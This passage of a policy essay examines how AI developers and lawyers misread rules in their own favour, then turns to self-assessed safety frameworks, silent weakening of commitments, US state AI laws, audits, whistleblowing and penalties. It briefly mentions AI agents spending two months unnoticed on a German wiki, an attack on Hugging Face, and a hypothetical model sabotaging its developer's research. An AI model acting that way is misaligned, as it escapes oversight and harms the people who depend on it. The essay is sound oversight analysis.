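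A car accident case is mostly about facts, and the students were playing litigants, whereas companies depend on lawyers' opinions about law. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, tested such opinions by surveying contestants in moot courts, where law students argue an invented appeal, at four American law schools over two years. Practising lawyers choose their clients and may pick the stronger side, but these students were assigned sides more or less at random. They overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had been given. The more overconfident students also tended to get worse marks for their written arguments. Half of the contestants had spent more than 30 hours on the case, although, according to Baratz (2013), in *Attorneys Beware*, those who spent longer were no more biased.

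*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes an experiment in which 391 law students took part in mock arguments of a real insider trading case, in groups of two advocates and a judge. Most had their roles for 40 minutes or less. Afterwards, over half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had represented the defendant. The share among students who had played judges was in between. Some students first read a reminder that they were now giving a neutral opinion and no longer arguing for a client, but it made no detectable difference.

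Working lawyers show something similar, though the evidence is less clean because nobody assigns their cases at random. UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* describes a survey of 481 American lawyers who gave the minimum result they would count as a win and how sure they were of getting it. In 44% of the cases they got less. *More Than a Feelin'* (2015), a law review article, cites figures on people who turned down a settlement and went to trial. Of the plaintiffs, 61% did worse than the offer they had refused, by $43,100 on average. Only 24% of defendants did worse than if they had settled, but by $1,140,000 on average. An AI developer is normally the defendant, so a small error in its lawyers' estimate can be very expensive. In the cost example above, a lawyer who puts the chance of a 1,500 million liability at 5% when it is really 10% makes a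 bad decision look good.

This bias is hard to find in the cases themselves, since nobody outside the companies has seen what their lawyers predicted. The Royal Free case is the closest to an example. The hospital and DeepMind were sure that the project was direct care, and the law firm the hospital hired for its audit largely agreed, but two officials with no stake in the project did not. Anthropic's emails suggest the opposite, because its staff saw the legal risk and did not explain it away.

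Companies' critics and regulators can have the same bias. Spamann points out that when two sides make different predictions, at least one must be wrong, but the difference alone does not show which. One group that criticized OpenAI over its safety framework had sponsored SB 53. The Italian regulator itself decided that it still had the power to fine OpenAI, and a court disagreed.

### Only disputed practices reach a judge

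The strongest reason to doubt all of these explanations is that there may be little to explain. Nobody complains about most of what AI companies do, and people usually settle or drop the complaints they do make. About 5% of American court disputes reach trial, according to Babcock and colleagues. Those tend to be the close ones, because a side with an obviously bad case has good reason to give up. Even a company with excellent judgement would therefore lose a fair number of the cases that reached a ruling.

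Suppose that developers adopt 1,000 doubtful practices, 20 of them lead to a ruling, and the developers lose 10. Their readings failed in half of the rulings but in only 1% of the practices. The disputes in the table are even less representative than those 20 rulings, since most of them became news because they involved a lot of money or many people.

Selection also hides cases where developers read the law too strictly. Some companies will have dropped a lawful practice because their lawyers were too cautious, and nobody sues over a product that never appeared. This weakens the claim that developers always err in their own favour. But unlawful practices may also go unchallenged. Clearview ran searches for British organisations for months before a newspaper exposed it, and no monitoring caught OpenAI's agents during their two months on a German wiki. The true rate of misreadings could be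 much lower or much higher than it appears from the rulings.

### Hindsight and reversed rulings

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Babcock and colleagues describe giving reasons why things could have gone differently as a partial remedy. Such reasons are easy to find for several of these cases. If Ross had gone to trial under Bibas's first opinion, a jury might have found fair use. A British tribunal accepted Clearview's main jurisdictional defence in 2023. Months before the dispute, a critic of OpenAI had been unsure what its framework required.

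Regulators and lower courts also made mistakes. The Upper Tribunal reversed the tribunal that had sided with Clearview, and the Illinois Supreme Court reversed an appeals court whose reasoning had helped Facebook. The Rome court annulled the Italian regulator's decision in full, so a company that loses its first ruling has not necessarily misread the law.

Of these reversals, only the one in Rome helped a developer, and it was about which country's regulator should decide. No higher court in these cases has yet found a practice lawful after a lower court found it unlawful. Higher courts have had few opportunities to do so, since Facebook and Anthropic both settled before an appeal court could consider whether they had broken the law.

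A fairer test of a reading is whether its weakness was visible when the company relied on it. By that test, Ross had an arguable case on fair use, and so did Anthropic on training. The Royal Free's reading was arguable when the hospital transferred the data, but less so after December 2016, when the government's adviser on confidentiality told the hospital she rejected it. Anthropic's reading on the pirated files was weak by the time its staff were avoiding them.

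### Parts that were cheap to change

Regulators and judges often rejected the way a company had carried out a practice rather than the practice itself. Alsup allowed training on books but objected to the pirated library. The Italian regulator penalised OpenAI for late paperwork and poor notices but left open whether training was lawful. The Royal Free kept Streams but could not justify the number of records it had handed over. Facebook could have offered face recognition in Illinois to anyone who agreed in writing. Clearview and Ross are the exceptions, because Clearview's whole business is the database and Ross wanted to replace the company whose work it had copied.

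Unsettled law is a good explanation for disputes over the core activity, such as whether training is fair use. It is a weaker explanation for failures to take inexpensive steps to comply, because a company that is unsure whether it needs consent can ask for it. Deliberate calculation does not explain those failures well either, since a company that had weighed the liability against the price of a consent form or a second-hand book should usually have paid. Deliberate calculation remains plausible where the penalty is small or cannot be collected.

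Two explanations remain for the failures that would have been easy to avoid, and they probably work together. Some organizations did not ask the legal question until the product existed, as the dates show for the Royal Free and OpenAI. People with a product to defend then found the answer they needed. The experiments make this second step likely, but no document from these cases proves it.

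## What the record implies for self-assessed compliance with safety rules

Facebook, Clearview and Ross interpreted rules that others had written, and the people affected could eventually complain or sue. A developer that decides whether a model is safe enough to release under its own safety framework interprets rules it wrote itself, usually relying on test results that only it has seen. The older disputes are therefore an imperfect guide to how reliable such decisions will be.

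### What carries over

Safety frameworks are at least as vague as the statutes in the older cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Companies also exempt themselves from safety rules, as Facebook did with photographs. xAI, for example, decided that its limit on lying did not apply to a coding model, and it did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

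Rulings on safety rules are likely to come as late as those in the older disputes, where the first ruling usually came two to five years after the practice began. Developers replace their models within months, so a ruling that slow would concern a model few people still use. The bias researchers found in law students and lawyers also isn't specific to privacy or copyright. Staff who have spent a year building a model have a stake in the outcome when they interpret its test results.

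### What is different

A company that wrote its own rule knows what it meant and can correct unclear wording without waiting for a legislature. But it can also write the rule loosely, or avoid a breach by amending the rule before it releases a model, which Facebook could not do with the Illinois biometric law.

The company also holds the evidence. Its engineers ran the tests and know their weaknesses, so they are better informed than any regulator on questions of fact, such as how often a model completed a simulated attack. But outsiders cannot check the engineers' answers, whereas Facebook's name suggestions appeared on its users' screens and anyone could read ChatGPT's privacy policy. The difference is one of degree, since the public learned about Anthropic's pirated library only through a lawsuit, and about the number of records DeepMind held only through a journalist.

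Most of the older disputes began with people who had a grievance, such as Facebook's users in Illinois or the writers whose books Anthropic had copied. A missing safeguard that leads to no accident injures nobody, so there may be nobody who can sue. Watchdog groups partly fill this gap. The Midas Project accused OpenAI the same month it released GPT-5.3-Codex, while Facebook's users sued four years after its face-recognition feature reached the United States. Published promises can therefore lead to complaints sooner, but they have not yet led to a ruling.

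Finally, the harm may be permanent. Facebook could delete its face templates and Anthropic could pay for the books, but no court can reverse an accident that kills more than 50 people, which is the kind of event the state laws are meant to prevent. The developer would suffer from such an accident too, and a model that sabotaged its developer's research would hurt the developer first, so developers have a reason to judge carefully that Facebook never had with face templates. But a developer would bear only part of the damage from an accident and the full cost of a delay.

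Developers are probably better than outsiders at measuring what their models can do, but they have no such advantage in deciding what a rule requires when one of the answers would delay a product. The February dispute over OpenAI's framework was mainly about what a rule required, because both sides had the same system card and disagreed about how to interpret a table.

### How well developers have kept their promises

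Rulings cover only practices that somebody contested. Several groups have scored all the major developers at once, which avoids that problem, but they had to rely mostly on what the companies published.

Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

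These scores partly measure disclosure. A company that guards its weights well and publishes nothing about it gets a zero. On the other hand, several companies got full marks for watermarking because they did not make audio or images.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made further safety commitments, including publishing a framework. The Midas Project concluded in February 2025 that ten of the companies had not publicly met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

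Publishing a safety framework means little if the company commits to little in it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected, since those industries have had decades to develop their practices, but a company that copied the best practice of each competitor would have scored 54%, which suggests that most could do much better now. The researchers also found the commitments so vague that it was often difficult to tell whether a company had kept them.

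Companies also change their promises, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how openly they do it. Zhu traced 710 commitments through every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each material change, such as a change to a commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The companies left out 118 of these. For another 134, they named the general area of the change but not what had changed or in which direction. Together these make up 64% of the material changes.

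Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new definition referred only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70% of these out of their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, a little under half of all changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Claude models did much of the coding, although their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only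 partly, and Zhu alone settled the disputed cases.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). On safety frameworks alone, the best grade was a B-. The reviewers are experts, but some are also campaigners, including a founder of Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

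The index's most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company may have good reasons for this, since stopping alone might let a less careful rival take the lead. But a promise protects nobody if the company withdraws it as the threshold gets closer, and SB 53 allows a company to do this if it publishes the change and its reasons.

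None of these researchers could observe whether a company followed its framework when it released a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. Disclosure may be getting worse, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that foundation model developers became less transparent in 2025 after improving the year before.

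### The case for letting developers judge

Developers employ most of the people who understand these models. Even after expanding in July, the EU's AI Office had fewer than 200 staff for all its work. In the United States, regulators and companies recruit from the same small group. Among the people who wrote or advised on a November 2026 report about implementing SB 53, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

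Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a first step, because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Once GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, the tests could no longer show that a model was below the High threshold. If a statute had required those tests, the legislature would have had to amend it almost at once.

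Excessive caution also does harm. When a company withholds a model that is good at finding software flaws, the people who repair them lose its help and the flaws stay open longer. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that AI companies have sometimes released models late in Europe or not at all, though companies may delay products for reasons unrelated to regulation. A strict reading of a testing rule could even reduce safety if it discouraged developers from testing for dangerous abilities.

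These are good arguments for letting developers design and run the tests and propose the safeguards, but weaker arguments for letting them decide what their promises mean, because an outsider doesn't need to know how to train a model to read a table.

### "Trust but verify" in three states

With SB 53, California tried to combine developers' expertise with outside checks. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that policymakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. This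 information should help legislators write better rules later.

SB 53 requires companies to report to the state but doesn't require anyone to inspect their test results, so the state trusts companies' accounts more than it verifies them. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also treat some basic choices as open, including how detailed a framework has to be.

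New York and Illinois adapted California's model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way and put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
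| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | No provisions | Protection, an anonymous internal channel and a state hotline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

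Only the states' attorneys general can sue for these penalties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of AI. The state laws may not last. KPMG (2026) warns that federal policy could lead to challenges against some of them. In late September, AI executives met President Trump to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

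### Asking first, or publishing the reading first

A company that doubts what a rule requires could ask the regulator before it acts. Meta did this with its plan to train on users' posts, and American taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service for a ruling on a planned transaction. None of the three state laws appears to offer a similar procedure. Asking first can cause delay. Meta waited eleven months, and a regulator with few staff might take longer to review a model's safety. A regulator that has negotiated a plan may also be reluctant to criticise it afterwards.

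A narrower procedure would avoid much of this. The regulator could answer only questions about what a rule means and leave the technical judgement to the company. OpenAI's question about autonomy and misalignment safeguards would have fitted on one page. But a company that doesn't notice an ambiguity, or prefers to ignore it, will never ask.

Publishing the interpretation before release is easier and doesn't require a regulator. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so critics could object only afterward. If it had published the same note a month earlier, they could have objected while OpenAI still had time to add safeguards. SB 53 does not encourage this, because it gives a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework, and the developer could release a model in the meantime. The EU's code of practice asks for a changelog and requires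 companies to send the AI Office each update within five business days.

Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions of its main framework, but not of the largest one. A reader relying on Anthropic's account of that revision could not identify 58 of its 86 material changes.

The objection to both ideas is that they punish companies for being open about how they interpret the law. OpenAI drew the complaint partly because it disclosed its interpretation, and companies that expect the same treatment may disclose less. Legislators could address this by exempting a company from penalties for following an interpretation it had published in advance, until a regulator rejected that interpretation. Regulators would then have to read what companies publish, because failing to object would in effect approve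 it.

### Doubt about a company's own words

If courts read ambiguous safety frameworks against the companies that drafted them, as they often do with contracts, a developer would gain nothing from unclear wording. A court that worried about penalising a company for an unclear rule could apply the stricter reading only to future conduct.

A more serious objection is that the approach works only on ambiguous wording. A promise that a company "may consider" a pause is clear and commits it to nothing. A harsher rule of interpretation would push companies towards such wording, or towards thin documents like the second framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53. The approach would therefore need a minimum standard for what a framework must promise. The state laws list the topics a framework must cover, but they leave the thresholds and most of the safeguards to the company.

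### Outside auditors

An auditor can see test results that the public cannot, and has no product to defend. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large developers' compliance, with rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published report. In California, Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the SB 813 scheme as voluntary, so a company with something to hide can probably stay out of it. Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws.

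The Royal Free case warns of the risk in letting an organization pay its own auditor, because the law firm that the hospital paid to audit it sided with the hospital against the Information Commissioner. Illinois's rules on conflicts of interest may help, but it would be safer for the state to choose the auditor and bill the company.

Testing AI models is also difficult for outsiders. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system could protect companies more than it protects people, presumably because a weak audit still gives a company a certificate to show. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed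 to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

When an auditor checks a company against the company's own framework, any faults in the framework limit the audit. If the framework is vague, the auditor may be unable to find a breach. If the company has weakened a promise without announcing it, the auditor will treat the weaker version as the standard. Audits would work better if auditors also had to report how they interpreted unclear clauses and which commitments had changed since the previous year.

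### Reports from companies and from their staff

With wider incident reporting, regulators would learn about failures that hurt nobody. Pilots in the United States can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually does not penalise those who promptly report an unintentional violation. California's reporting threshold, by contrast, left out the attack on Hugging Face. New York's and Illinois's shorter 72-hour deadlines would not necessarily have changed that, because they apply only to incidents that companies must report, and both laws closely follow California's definitions.

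OpenAI has itself asked for a broader duty. The main objection is that a developer running millions of automated tests might send regulators thousands of trivial reports, which somebody has to sort. A rule limited to models that reach systems outside the developer's control would be easier to manage. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the takeover of the German wiki, if OpenAI had noticed the takeover in time. Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them, so a promise of leniency like the one for pilots would probably produce more reports.

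Employees can reveal what a company does not report, so they matter more under safety rules than in the older cases, none of which appears to have started with a staff complaint. California protects certain employees who report dangers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group covered and weakened the safeguards. Illinois requires monthly updates to employees who report anonymously and quarterly summaries for directors. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The Future of Life Institute found that even a reasonable policy can fail in practice, citing Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

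Whistleblowing works best against concealment, such as a falsified test, because an engineer who knows about it has something definite to report. It works less well when managers may have misread an ambiguous clause, since an engineer can offer only an opinion and may share the managers' bias. Some employees will also report ordinary disagreements or reveal security details, which is a reason to send reports to a state office that can keep them confidential.

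### Larger penalties

For a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, and $3 million is 0.6%. The EU can fine such a company up to €15 million. By the same arithmetic as for fines in the older disputes, either American penalty would rarely make it worthwhile to delay a major release. The total could be higher if each day or each model counted as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what a violation of a framework is.

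If legislators raised penalties and changed nothing else, a company that faced a fine of 3% of its revenue for breaking a voluntary promise would promise less. The fine would not deter staff who sincerely believe they are complying, although it would give executives a reason to ask a sceptical lawyer before the release. It would therefore make sense to set a minimum standard for frameworks before raising penalties, and to make the penalties heaviest for concealing test results, which a company can hardly defend as an honest misreading.

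The threat of a large penalty can influence a company's decision before an accident, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that. For the gravest risks, a check before release is therefore more useful than a fine afterwards, even if the check is only a second reading of the rule by someone with no stake in the product.
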